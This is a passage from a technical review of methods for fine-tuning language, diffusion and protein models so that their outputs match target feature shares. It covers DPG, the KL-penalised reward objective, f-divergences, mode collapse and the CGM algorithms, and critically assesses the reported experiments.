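| Mixed, business | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Mixed, science | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every share moved in the right direction, and a single training run could raise some shares while lowering others. The two shares that needed to fall or barely change ended within two percentage points of their targets. The shares that had to rise all ended below their targets, and science, the rarest feature, missed by the most. The four-way experiment is especially demanding because its desired shares add up to 100%, so every biography must belong to one of the four professions unless some count for two. The shares added up to about 43% before training and 74% after.

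A biography counts as "science" if it contains at least one word from a list that includes "philosopher", "historian" and "student". Most of the random examples of science biographies in Khalifa and colleagues' paper are about philosophers. The target keeps the base model's proportions within a group, so if most of the base model's "science" biographies were about philosophers, raising the share of science biographies to 100% would produce few biographies of chemists.

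### Where the shortfall comes from

A fine-tuned model can miss the desired share because a badly estimated λ made the target wrong, or because the model has not reached the target. Khalifa and colleagues' two-step method lets us distinguish these causes. A pointwise constraint has no λ to estimate, so any shortfall comes from training. For the distributional constraints, the loose stopping rule for λ can explain at most ten percentage points of the shortfall on any one feature. The science share ended 20 points short, so training accounts for at least ten of those points. The share of women ended 13 points short, so training accounts for at least three points and perhaps all 13.

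To test whether DPG was the cause, Khalifa and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on samples from an exact target. They generated a million texts with GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They set 500 of these aside for validation and trained GPT-2 on the rest. When the model best predicted the validation texts, only 56% of its own output contained the word. Further training raised this share but made the predictions worse, which meant the model was memorising its training texts. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a hint that a network like GPT-2 cannot easily meet such a constraint strictly while staying close to the original model. However, they had only about 4,100 training texts, and with more the share might have risen further before the model began to memorise.

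Kruszewski and colleagues repeated the "amazing" task with *disco*, their open-source Python library. The user specifies a base model, the features and their desired averages, and the library returns the target as an object that can score texts but cannot generate them. A second component then runs DPG. Their best model used the word in 57% of its texts, and D(p ‖ π) was 1.47 nats.

For a pointwise target, this divergence splits into two parts. A model that used "amazing" in 57% of its texts, with those texts in the right proportions, would be ln(1/0.57), or 0.56 nats, from the target. The other 0.91 nats come from wrong proportions among the texts that contain the word. The visible failure, the 43% of texts without the word, therefore accounts for less of the error than the distortion among texts that have it.

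The same experiment shows that the share of texts containing "amazing" can be misleading on its own. Kruszewski and colleagues varied the batch size from 128 to 4,096 texts while keeping the total number of samples the same. The small batches gave acceptable shares but very large divergences from the target, which the researchers interpret as damage to the model.

*disco* can also filter the fine-tuned model's output, keeping texts according to the ratio P(x)/π(x). This removes the texts without the word and corrects the proportions of the rest. It raised the share of texts with the word to 100% and lowered the divergence to 0.08 nats, but discarded 90% of the texts.

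### The evidence on preserved abilities

To check for damage, Khalifa and colleagues measured divergence from GPT-2 and repetition within and between texts. They also compared vocabularies, using 4,000 texts that met the constraint from each of the 17 tasks, and found that DPG's texts contained more rare words than those of the other methods.

An appendix compares DPG with two other ways of controlling sentiment: PPLM, which steers GPT-2's internal activations during generation, and CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that takes a code for the desired style. Khalifa and colleagues had each method continue five short openings, such as "The pizza", and measured the perplexity of the results, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. For positive sentiment, perplexity was 13.5 for DPG, 29.3 for PPLM and 76.5 for CTRL, or 26.8 for CTRL with its developers' recommended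 settings. But they computed perplexity with GPT-2 small, and the DPG model is a copy of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to stay close to the original. Its low perplexity is therefore better evidence of that closeness than of quality. CTRL with its recommended settings also produced more positive texts than DPG, 78% against 56%.

All these measurements cover only the kind of text the models had learned to generate. Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Korbak and colleagues report testing a fine-tuned model on an unrelated task, even in the appendices. Korbak and colleagues identify catastrophic forgetting in their runs by repetition within the generated texts. The "no Catastrophic Forgetting" in their title therefore means that the output stayed varied and close to the base model's, but the model may still have lost other skills.

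## How reward-based fine-tuning relates to a target distribution

PPO with a penalty, DPG's closest rival in the GPT-2 experiments, has no explicit target distribution. It maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · D(π ‖ a)

where E averages over texts from the model π, r(x) is the reward for a text, and β sets the price of moving away from the base model a. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of making a language model behave as people want, has the same objective, with a reward model that predicts human preferences. Korbak and colleagues proved that the objective nevertheless has a target distribution, and that it is an exponential tilt of the base model.

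### The optimum of the penalised reward

Define the distribution

p(x) = a(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

and write out the divergence of the model from it:

D(π ‖ p) = E[ ln π(x) − ln a(x) − r(x)/β ] + ln Z = ln Z − J(π)/β

Since Z doesn't depend on π, any increase in J lowers the divergence by that increase divided by β. The divergence is zero only when π equals p, so p is the unique optimum, and the maximum of J is β · ln Z. Ziegler and colleagues had stated the formula for the optimum in 2019 without deriving it.

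Without the penalty, a model can maximise its average reward by repeating one top-scoring text. If only one text has the top score, repeating it is the only optimum. If every biography of a woman earns 1 and every other biography earns 0, repeating a single woman's biography scores as well as producing all the biographies of women in their original proportions, because the objective has no term for variety.

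### What β does to a prevalence

With the reward of 1 for a biography of a woman, the tilt multiplies the probability of each such biography by exp(1/β) before rescaling. At a base prevalence of 7.4%, the optimum depends on β as follows:

| β | Women at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.1% |
| 0.396 | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 92.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

The value of β that gives 50% is 1/2.53, the reciprocal of the λ computed earlier for the same target. Choosing β for another reason, such as stable training, also sets the prevalence, if unintentionally. The same β can affect other features quite differently. The word "Wikileaks" occurs in about eight of every million GPT-2 texts, so a reward of 1 for using it, with β at 0.1, would raise its prevalence to only 15%.

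If the reward is 1 for outputs with a feature and 0 for those without it, 1/β is the change in the feature's log-odds, although Korbak and colleagues describe β as a parameter "without a clear meaning". Calculating the feature's new prevalence from that change also requires its base rate.

### Can a reward for single outputs express a share?

Korbak and colleagues share Khalifa and colleagues' objection that rewards for single texts cannot express a share such as 50%. This is right about a reward that someone fixes in advance, such as 1 for every woman. However, once λ is known, one can set the reward to

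r(x) = β · λ·φ(x)

and the optimum becomes a(x) · exp(λ·φ(x))/Z, which is exactly the target distribution for the constraint. The reward still looks at one text at a time. Knowledge of the whole distribution enters beforehand, when λ is estimated from the base model's samples. Smith and colleagues' CGM-reward algorithm is built on this.

Training with a constant reward for biographies of women can stop at 50% because the penalty on each text depends on how often the model already produces it. The net reward for a text is r(x) − β · ln(π(x)/a(x)). With β = 0.396 and fixed proportions within each group, the net reward at the start is 1 for a woman's biography and 0 for a man's, so training raises the share of women. At 50%, both are 0.24 and the share stops changing. If the share overshoots to 70%, the net reward is 0.11 for a woman's biography and 0.45 for a man's, so training lowers the share.

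The tilt can match any target p that gives some probability to every text the base model can produce, because the reward β · ln(p(x)/a(x)) has p as its optimum. This reward is positive where the base model gives too little probability and negative where it gives too much. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) works through an example in which such a reward recovers a chosen mixture of two Gaussian distributions exactly. Korbak and colleagues also object that the tilt has a restrictive form, unlike the freely chosen targets of DPG, but the choice between reward maximisation and distribution matching doesn't limit which shares one can ask for. In practice, the rewards in RLHF come from human preferences, and nobody solves for the distribution they imply.

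### Different divergences from the same target

Penalised reward training minimises the reverse KL divergence, D(π ‖ p), while DPG minimises the forward KL divergence, D(p ‖ π). Both are zero only when π equals the target p, so a network that could represent the target and was trained perfectly would reach it with either one. The choice matters when the network can only approximate the target.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, generalised DPG to a whole family of divergences. Their method, f-DPG, minimises

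D_f(π ‖ p) = Σₓ p(x) · f( π(x)/p(x) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. (Texts with zero probability under the target need an extra term.) Differentiating gives Σₓ f′(π(x)/p(x)) · ∇π(x), and since ∇π(x) = π(x) · ∇ln π(x), the gradient is

average over π of f′( π(x)/p(x) ) · ∇ln π(x)

This has the form of an ordinary reinforcement-learning update in which −f′ plays the part of the reward, so one can estimate it from the model's own samples. Four choices of f lead to the following pseudo-rewards, shifted by a constant so that each is zero where the model agrees with the target:

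| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Target gives the text 1,000 times the model's probability | Model gives it 1,000 times the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | 999 | −0.999 |
| Reverse KL | ln(p/π) | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ln(1 + p/π) − ln 2 | 6.2 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | ½ or −½ | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the forward KL, a text that the model produces far too rarely gets a very large reward, which makes up for how rarely it is sampled. A text produced at a thousandth of its target rate gets a reward of 999, so its average contribution to the gradient is weighted by nearly its full target probability. This contribution is correct on average but very noisy. Under the reverse KL, the same text contributes less than a hundredth as much, so training does little to recover texts the model has dropped. The reverse KL also heavily penalizes texts that are very unlikely under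 the target. Together, these effects can lead the model to cover only part of the target distribution.

Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, resembles the reverse KL for texts the model produces too rarely and the forward KL for texts it produces too often. Its pseudo-reward is moderate in both cases.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Go and colleagues tested the four divergences mostly on the smallest GPT-2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the sentiment task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's score and β was 0.1, so the target was proportional to a(x) times the score to the tenth power. Here f-DPG with the reverse KL is the same as standard penalised reward training. It produced the most positive texts but did badly on every divergence except the reverse KL. Its samples also repeated one another more than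 those from the forward KL, with a Self-BLEU of 0.70 against 0.62. Of the four divergences, Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

A second task required texts to contain one of four words, the rarest of which was "Wikileaks". A strict rule makes the reverse KL infinite, because the network always gives some probability to texts that the target excludes. Go and colleagues therefore used the reverse KL only with a softer target based on a reward for the word. On average, the word appeared in 66% of texts with Jensen–Shannon, 60% with total variation, 60% with the reverse KL and 45% with the forward KL. The first three are too close to rank, given reported spreads of 12 to 20 percentage points. Surprisingly, the forward KL method came last even when Go and colleagues measured success by the forward KL. They suspect that its noisy gradients are the cause. The reverse KL showed no clear loss of variety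 between samples in this task.

They also returned to distributional constraints, asking for biographies that were all about science and half about women. Every alternative beat the original DPG, and the reverse KL came closest to the target but with lower entropy, a sign of less varied output. In another experiment, a classifier scored how favourably GPT-2 wrote about Muslims. The average score started at 0.385, and the target was 0.568, the score for Christians. Training raised it to about 0.455 on average, less than 40% of the way. Total variation did poorly here because its pseudo-reward jumps between ½ and −½ even when the model is almost right.

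Larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, met the sentiment preference better, but the differences between the divergences remained.

To separate the effect of the divergence from the limits of the network, Go and colleagues took a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2, a target the network could certainly represent. With the reverse KL, entropy fell sharply at first, but the model then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution.

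The model had also lost its ability to summarise news articles after the fine-tuning on film reviews. Training it to match the original model's distribution largely restored this ability, though the training used no summaries. This is some evidence that matching a model on ordinary text also makes behaviour more similar on another task. But the target was the original model itself, so the result doesn't show which abilities survive when the target differs from the original.

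### Does the target collapse, or only the training?

Language models often lose variety under reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about the cause. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. At the optimum, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities is

p(x)/p(y) = ( a(x)/a(y) ) · exp( (r(x) − r(y))/β )

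If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by only 0.1, then at a penalty weight of β = 0.001, described as a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A perfectly trained model would then produce almost nothing but the top-scoring answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse in the sense that the optimum gives some probability to everything the base model can produce, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would practically never be sampled.

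The argument is less convincing when all correct answers earn the same reward. The exponential is then 1, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between any two of them for any β. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a failure, because they want every good answer to have a high probability, and an answer that was rare among the correct ones stays rare. But this is the desired result for someone who wants to preserve the base model's behaviour.

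Their own experiment suggests that training causes some collapse beyond what the target distribution implies. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, equally for answering "1" or "2". In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers. In most runs this was "1", which the base model preferred, so apparently in some it was "2". The target cannot explain the runs that ended with "2", because "1" is still the more likely answer at the optimum.

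GX-Chen and colleagues address this by changing the reward so that all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. Each answer x above a quality threshold receives the reward of a common good answer z plus β · ln(a(z)/a(x)). Many runs on the number task then produced "1" and "2" about equally often. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the direction of the penalty, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 for two standard methods. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger gain is notable, and a measure of variety in meaning did not improve. This is another case in which a reward for single outputs sets the shape of a distribution, although the method deliberately abandons the base model's proportions.

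*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward itself, which the penalty only counteracts. Its solution is to divide each reward by the output's current probability. This gives DPG's weight, P(x)/π(x), with the reward in place of P.

Using a forward penalty instead of a reverse one differs from training with a forward divergence to the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward penalty, D(a ‖ π), changes the target itself to β · a(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the biographies at β = 0.1, the forward penalty gives 91% women and the reverse penalty gives 99.9%, so the shift is smaller, but the percentage still depends on β.

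The evidence on whether a forward or reverse KL penalty works better is mixed. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that models trained with the usual reverse penalty discarded valid ways of reasoning, as shown by a much higher forward KL from the base model. But in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a small Qwen model did better at mathematics with the reverse penalty, probably because the forward one kept more randomness than was useful. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither penalty prevents a model from losing solution strategies.

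A prevalence constraint avoids the extreme case, where relative probabilities change by a factor of 10⁴³. Moving the share of women from 7.4% to 50% multiplies the probability of a woman's biography relative to a man's by 12.5. All the biographies in a group get the same reward, so if a model trained towards this target starts repeating itself, the cause is the training rather than the target.

### Distribution matching for reasoning models

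Reasoning models learn largely from rewards that a program can check, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explicit target for this training, which removes the base model's wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. This is the pointwise target from earlier, applied to each problem separately. Penalised reward training has the same target as β approaches zero, so the paper attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL rather than to the target.

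α-DPG uses the pseudo-reward (p/π)^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10 to limit noise. At α = 0, the method minimises DPG's forward KL, apart from the cap. As α approaches 1, every correct answer receives nearly the same pseudo-reward, and the method becomes plain reward maximisation.

An example from the paper's appendix shows how the choice of divergence changes which model fits the target better. Of three possible answers, the first and third are correct, so the target is (0.5, 0, 0.5). One model spreads its answers almost evenly, (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), and another mostly repeats one correct answer, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The forward KL is lower for the even model, at 0.42 against 0.57. At α = 0.9 the order reverses, with 3.47 for the even model and 1.33 for the repetitive one, because the penalty for wrong answers now outweighs the penalty for lost variety.

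They tested the method on proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check mathematical proofs automatically. They trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled proofs is correct, so pass@1 measures reliability and pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve given 256 attempts. They mainly compared the method with GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem.

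| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, favouring unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty made the model more reliable, but the model solved a net 11 fewer problems than the 173 the base model could solve. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, it produced 16 identical proofs. α-DPG with low values of α avoided this loss and still improved reliability. However, the best α-DPG model solved only three more problems than GRPO with a strong penalty, and GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs matched α-DPG at α = 0.9. The results are clearer evidence of a trade-off between reliability and variety than of an advantage for α-DPG over simpler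 remedies.

They also don't settle the dispute about the target. The plain GRPO runs had β = 0, and with no penalty and equal rewards, every distribution over correct proofs is optimal, including one that always produces the same proof. With β = 0.1, an optimal model would solve a problem 99.5% of the time if the base model solved it 1% of the time, but the trained model averaged 60.7% on the test problems. Some shortfall is natural because those problems were new, but the model was probably still far from its theoretical optimum when training stopped.

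Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the choice of divergence matters because it changes the path of training or because it changes the best approximation the network can reach. They suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would matter.

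## Penalising the gap between actual and desired statistics

A model can match an estimated target perfectly and still miss the desired share, because an error in the tilt parameter shifts the target itself. Smith and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2026, describe a method that needs no such estimate. CGM-relax ("CGM" stands for "calibrating generative models") measures the model's averages during training and penalises their distance from the desired ones. Its loss is

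L(π) = ‖ E[φ(x)] − μ ‖² + λ · D(π ‖ a)

where the double bars mean the sum of the squared gaps over all the features. This λ is not the tilt parameter, for which Khalifa and colleagues use the same letter. It is a penalty weight that the user chooses, and a lower value puts more emphasis on the constraint and less on staying close to the base model. Smith and colleagues call the tilt parameter α.

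They prove that the ideal solution for any given λ is again an exponential tilt of the base model, with

α = (2/λ) · (μ − the average of φ at the solution)

The remaining gap is therefore λα/2, which is never exactly zero unless the base model already meets the constraint. For the biographies, with a base prevalence of 7.4% and a target of 50%, the formula gives:

| λ | Women at the optimum |
|---|---|
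| 1 | 14.1% |
| 0.1 | 39.5% |
| 0.01 | 48.8% |
| 0.001 | 49.9% |

With a constant reward for biographies of women, lowering the penalty weight too far pushes their share past 50% and almost to 100%. This can't happen with CGM-relax, because its gradient is the same as that of penalised reward training where the reward for each one is (2/λ) times the current gap, 50% minus their share. At λ = 0.1, the reward starts at 8.5, falls to 2.1 as the share reaches 39.5%, and would turn negative above 50%.

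In theory, then, λ should be as small as possible. In simulations, however, models trained with a very small λ met the constraint but ended up further from the base model than necessary, presumably because such a weak penalty does little to correct unnecessary changes. Smith and colleagues therefore train with several values of λ and compare the results.

### Correcting the estimate of the gap

The program has to estimate the average of φ from a batch of samples, and squaring the estimated gap introduces a bias. Suppose half the lawyers in a model's stories are women and half are men, as desired, so the true gap is zero. A batch of 64 stories will rarely contain exactly 32 of each, and these chance deviations don't cancel across batches because their squares are never negative. With M outputs per batch, the squared gap is too high on average by the variance of φ divided by M. If every story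 counts as +1 or −1, the excess is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is the true squared gap of a model in which 56% of the lawyers have the same gender.

This bias could push the model towards stories that leave the lawyer's gender unclear. The excess is smaller when φ varies less, and the gender feature varies less when more stories are unclear, because they count as 0. With λ = 0.01 and 64 stories per batch, minimising the average of the uncorrected estimate would multiply the odds of an unclear story by about 4.8. In the invented example from earlier, where 10% of the base model's stories are unclear, the share would rise to about 40% instead of 12%.

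Smith and colleagues correct the estimate by subtracting the expected excess, which they compute from the batch itself:

squared gap ≈ ‖ φ̄ − μ ‖² − s²/M

Here φ̄ is the batch average and s² is the sample variance. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be negative for a single batch.

### The training loop

1. Sample M outputs from the current model and compute their features. For Gemma, M was 512, with 64 stories for each of eight professions.
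2. For each output, compute ln(π(x)/a(x)). The average of these values estimates the divergence from the base model.
3. Subtract from each value the average of the others in the batch. Like the baseline in DPG, this reduces noise without changing the gradient on average.
4. Add λ times the divergence to the corrected squared gap, and adjust the model's weights to lower the sum.
5. Repeat with new samples.

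Step 4 needs a trick because the random choice of samples has no derivative. The program multiplies each output's contribution by π(x)/π′(x), where π′ is a frozen copy of the current model. This ratio always equals 1, but its derivative is ∇ln π(x), so the gradient accounts for how changing the weights changes which outputs are likely.

The loop requires a model that can generate samples and compute their probabilities. Language models can do both directly. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image or a structure in many small steps, and the probability of its final output is hard to compute, so Smith and colleagues treat the whole sequence of steps as the output. The method doesn't work for generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image model, because the probabilities of their outputs can't be computed in practice.

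### CGM-reward

CGM-reward estimates α from samples of the base model, as Khalifa and colleagues do, and then trains the model to minimise

D(π ‖ a) − E[α·φ(x)]

Apart from a constant, this is the reverse KL divergence from the estimated target. CGM-reward has no penalty weight to choose, so a single training run may be enough.

Smith and colleagues recommend trying it first when computing power is limited. If the result is poor, they suggest CGM-relax with a full search over penalty weights, which reduced the gap more reliably in their experiments. The search can take a lot of computing time, since each additional weight requires another training run, and a run took 48 hours for one of their protein models.

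### Rare events and many constraints

Smith and colleagues tested the limits of both algorithms on artificial distributions for which they could calculate the ideal solution. Each distribution was a mixture of separate clusters, and the task was to change how often a diffusion model produced samples from each cluster.

In one test they tried to halve the probability of a rare cluster, using batches of 100 samples. Both algorithms reduced the error by 80–90% when the initial probability was 0.01, and by about 50% when it was 0.001. They call the second result surprising, because at 0.001 only about one batch in ten contains a sample from the cluster. However, the error appears to be the square of the gap between the actual and desired probabilities. If so, halving the error closes only about 30% of the gap, and the probability fell from 0.001 to about 0.00085, short of the target of 0.0005.

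Making a rare cluster common was easier. The algorithms raised a cluster's probability from 0.001 to the desired 0.8 with a KL divergence from the original model of about 5 nats, close to the theoretical minimum. This direction was probably easier because a cluster appears in more batches as its probability rises, which speeds up training, whereas a cluster that is becoming rarer provides less and less information. When the starting probability was below 0.001, CGM-reward left the model unchanged, while CGM-relax either did the same or came close to the ideal solution, depending on whether enough samples from the cluster happened to appear.

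The algorithms differed most when there were many constraints. The task was to raise up to 1,000 independent yes-or-no features from 50% to 80% each, with batches of 10,000 samples. CGM-relax removed most of the error even with 1,000 constraints. CGM-reward did well with fewer than ten, but above about 30, estimating α usually failed. CGM-relax still did better when Smith and colleagues gave CGM-reward the exact α, so the estimate is not CGM-reward's only weakness.

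Meeting so many constraints requires a large change to the model. Each feature adds at least 0.19 nats, so even the ideal solution for 1,000 features is 193 nats from the base model. CGM-relax moved the model further than that, and the excess grew in proportion to the number of constraints.

### Children's stories

Smith and colleagues trained one low-rank adapter for Gemma on eight professions at once by minimising the sum of eight losses. The prompt already asked for male and female characters with roughly equal probability, which had reduced the imbalance but not removed it. A simple program determined each character's gender from the pronoun at the start of the story's second sentence. If there was none, it looked for a title or first name in the opening sentence.

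They measured imbalance as the difference between the numbers of male and female characters, divided by their sum, so 0 means equal numbers and 1 means all characters have the same gender. Their version of Khalifa and colleagues' method reduced the average imbalance by about 81%, and CGM-relax reduced it by up to 94%. If a profession started with 18% women and 82% men, an 81% reduction would bring it to 44% women, and a 94% reduction to 48%.

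CGM-reward did slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance from the base model. The difference was statistically significant, but a more refined version of the older method might have done as well. Korbak and colleagues had improved DPG by subtracting Z, and the formula that Smith and colleagues give for their version of the older method doesn't include that step.

CGM-relax moved the model further from the base than either of the others, reaching a symmetrised KL of nearly 1.7 nats per story. Balancing a profession with 18% women and 82% men exactly requires only 0.49 nats. If the eight professions started with about that imbalance, most of the change at the weakest penalty was unnecessary for balancing them.

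The adapter also affected professions it was not trained on. Smith and colleagues tested six of these, and four became significantly more balanced while two became less balanced.

A model could also meet the gender constraint by never indicating anyone's gender. One of the printed stories from the fine-tuned model is similar, in that its teacher is called Ray and no pronoun refers to Ray.

The divergence term penalises this solution heavily. In the invented example with 10% unclear stories, balancing women and men adds 0.20 nats of divergence, while making every story unclear adds ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Since the measured divergence stayed below 1.7 nats, the model can't have made every story unclear if about 10% of the base model's stories were unclear. Hiding the gender more often would also not have improved the measured imbalance if the ratio of women to men in the remaining stories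 had stayed the same, because the measure leaves out unclear stories.

Neither argument rules out a partial shift. If 10% of the stories were unclear at the start, a divergence of 1.7 nats would allow more than half of the stories to become unclear while the rest became balanced. Counting the unclear stories before and after training would show whether this happened.

The evidence that the stories kept their quality is four printed examples from before training and four from after. The later ones are about as simple and coherent as the earlier ones. But with so few examples, a fault could easily rise from 2% of stories to 10% without appearing in them. The later stories also come from a model trained with a penalty weight of 0.1, and that model should have changed less than those trained with lower weights.

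### Protein structures

Smith and colleagues also applied CGM to two models that generate protein backbones, the three-dimensional shapes of the amino-acid chain. Genie2 is a diffusion model with 15 million parameters, and ESM3-open is a protein language model with 1.4 billion. People usually run such models with reduced randomness, which makes more of the structures plausible but reduces their variety. In particular, both models produce too few structures rich in beta strands, the extended segments found in many natural proteins alongside coiled segments called alpha helices.

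The constraints came from CATH, a database of natural protein structures. Each of 99 yes-or-no features is true when a backbone's share of helix is at or below one cutoff and its share of strand is at or below another. Matching how often each feature occurs in CATH roughly reproduces the joint distribution of the two shares. *Finetuning Generative Models to Match Feature Distributions* introduces a kernel-based version of CGM for matching the whole distribution of a feature instead of a list of averages.

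CGM-relax reduced the divergence between the generated and natural distributions of helix and strand nearly fivefold for Genie2 and about twofold for ESM3-open. Smith and colleagues describe this as an improvement in diversity, though the divergence covers only these two properties. CGM-reward, with just 15 constraints, reduced the divergence by factors of 2 and 1.6, respectively.

CGM-relax also increased the number of implausible structures. To test a backbone, Smith and colleagues had one program propose eight amino-acid sequences for it and another predict how each would fold. A backbone failed if none of the predictions came within two ångströms of its original shape. After CGM-relax, 14% of Genie2's backbones failed, more than before. But raising Genie2's sampling noise, the obvious way to get more variety, led to a failure rate of 74%, and raising ESM3-open's sampling temperature led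 to 97%.

So CGM-relax is a much better way to get varied structures than adding randomness, but it does not fully preserve their quality. Some of the loss may be unavoidable if the base model's strand-rich backbones fail more often than its others, as with the less coherent biographies in the earlier example. Reweighting the base model's own samples to match the target would show how much of the loss comes from this difference and how much from training.

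### Animal pictures

The image experiment used TarFlow, a model with 463 million parameters that generates pictures of cats, dogs or wildlife on request. The wildlife class contains six kinds of animal, and the aim was for each to appear in 16.7% of the wildlife pictures. A language model that the paper calls GPT o5-mini labelled the pictures. Smith and colleagues mark some of its labels as wrong in the examples they print.

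| Label | Training photographs | Base model | After CGM-relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 26.2% | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Leopard | 20.0% | 27.0% | 16.7% |
| Cheetah | 12.9% | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| Tiger | 22.5% | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Wolf | 9.0% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Fox | 9.3% | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| None of these | 0.1% | 0.3% | 8.3% |

Wolves and foxes, which the base model rarely produced, ended close to their targets. Tigers became rarer although they were already too rare. The total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101. This calculation seems to exclude the pictures in the last row, many of which show domestic cats or dogs. If we treat them as a seventh category that should be empty, the distance falls from 0.31 to about 0.15, so the improvement is twofold rather than threefold.

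The constraints allowed these pictures. Smith and colleagues constrained the shares of only five of the six animals, leaving out the cheetah, because almost every picture from the base model shows one of the six. The sixth share is therefore practically determined by the other five, and such redundancy makes it hard to estimate α for CGM-reward. But with five shares fixed at 16.7%, the remaining 16.5% could be cheetahs or anything else. The ideal solution would still leave wrong animals at about 0.3%, because it would change their probability by the same factor as the cheetahs'. The 8.3% is therefore a failure of training. A sixth constraint might have helped CGM-relax, which does not depend on the estimate of α.

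Image quality also declined by the standard measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which rose from 15.9 to 21.0. FID compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The change in the mix of animals doesn't explain the rise, because Smith and colleagues compared the calibrated model with training photographs reweighted to equal shares. They attribute it to the wrong animals and to pictures that blend several animals. CGM-reward avoided this damage, but it left the model close to where it started and failed to correct the shares.

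Smith and colleagues' own measurements show a loss of quality for the images and proteins, so their conclusion that CGM reduces calibration error "while preserving generation quality" is too strong for both. It may be true for the stories, but the evidence is limited.

### Other methods for diffusion models

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues had already adjusted the shares of groups in pictures from text-to-image diffusion models. Their method moves the generated images towards the desired shares using optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another with the least total change. To preserve everything else, they keep a frozen copy of the original model and penalise differences between its images and the new ones, as measured by two image-recognition networks, CLIP and DINO. A further penalty keeps faces similar to real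 photographs. These penalties protect the content of individual images, whereas the KL penalty in CGM protects the relative frequencies of different images. Smith and colleagues say that the method falls short of the desired shares. They did not run it on the animal pictures because it requires a classifier that gives probabilities.

*Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro, 2024) constrains whole distributions instead of averages. According to *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026), it requires the model to stay close in KL divergence to one or more reference distributions. A 2026 follow-up by Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues constrains averages, so it is closer to CGM. It alternates between updating the model and adjusting a separate penalty weight for each constraint based on how far the model is from meeting it. Since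 the penalty weights keep changing until the gaps close, this should in principle avoid the gap of λα/2 that remains in CGM-relax.

Smith and colleagues tried a generalised version of this approach in their simulations. It was better than CGM-relax at halving the probability of a rare cluster, worse at making a rare cluster common, and about as good when there were many constraints. They prefer CGM-relax because the alternative also requires tuning how often to update the Lagrange multipliers.

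## Rates that must hold prompt by prompt

The biography model generates texts without a prompt, so its output has a single share of women. An assistant has a separate output distribution, and therefore a separate share, for every prompt. Suppose that 10% of the engineers and 90% of the nurses in its stories are women. If users ask for engineers and nurses equally often, half of the characters are women. The model meets a 50% constraint on average but misses it by 40 percentage points on each prompt.

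Training towards the average would change nothing, because the base model already meets that constraint and so the target distribution is the base model itself. Reaching 50% on both prompts requires λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for the engineer prompt and λ ≈ −2.2 for the nurse prompt. No single λ can do both, so each prompt needs its own target distribution.

Someone also has to decide which prompts the constraint covers. If a user asks for a story about her brother, who is a nurse, the nurse should be a man every time. The 50% rate should apply only where the prompt leaves the gender open, and nobody can list all such prompts in advance. Smith and colleagues summed one loss for each of eight professions, but an assistant's behaviour has to carry over to prompts outside the training set.

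### One target for each prompt

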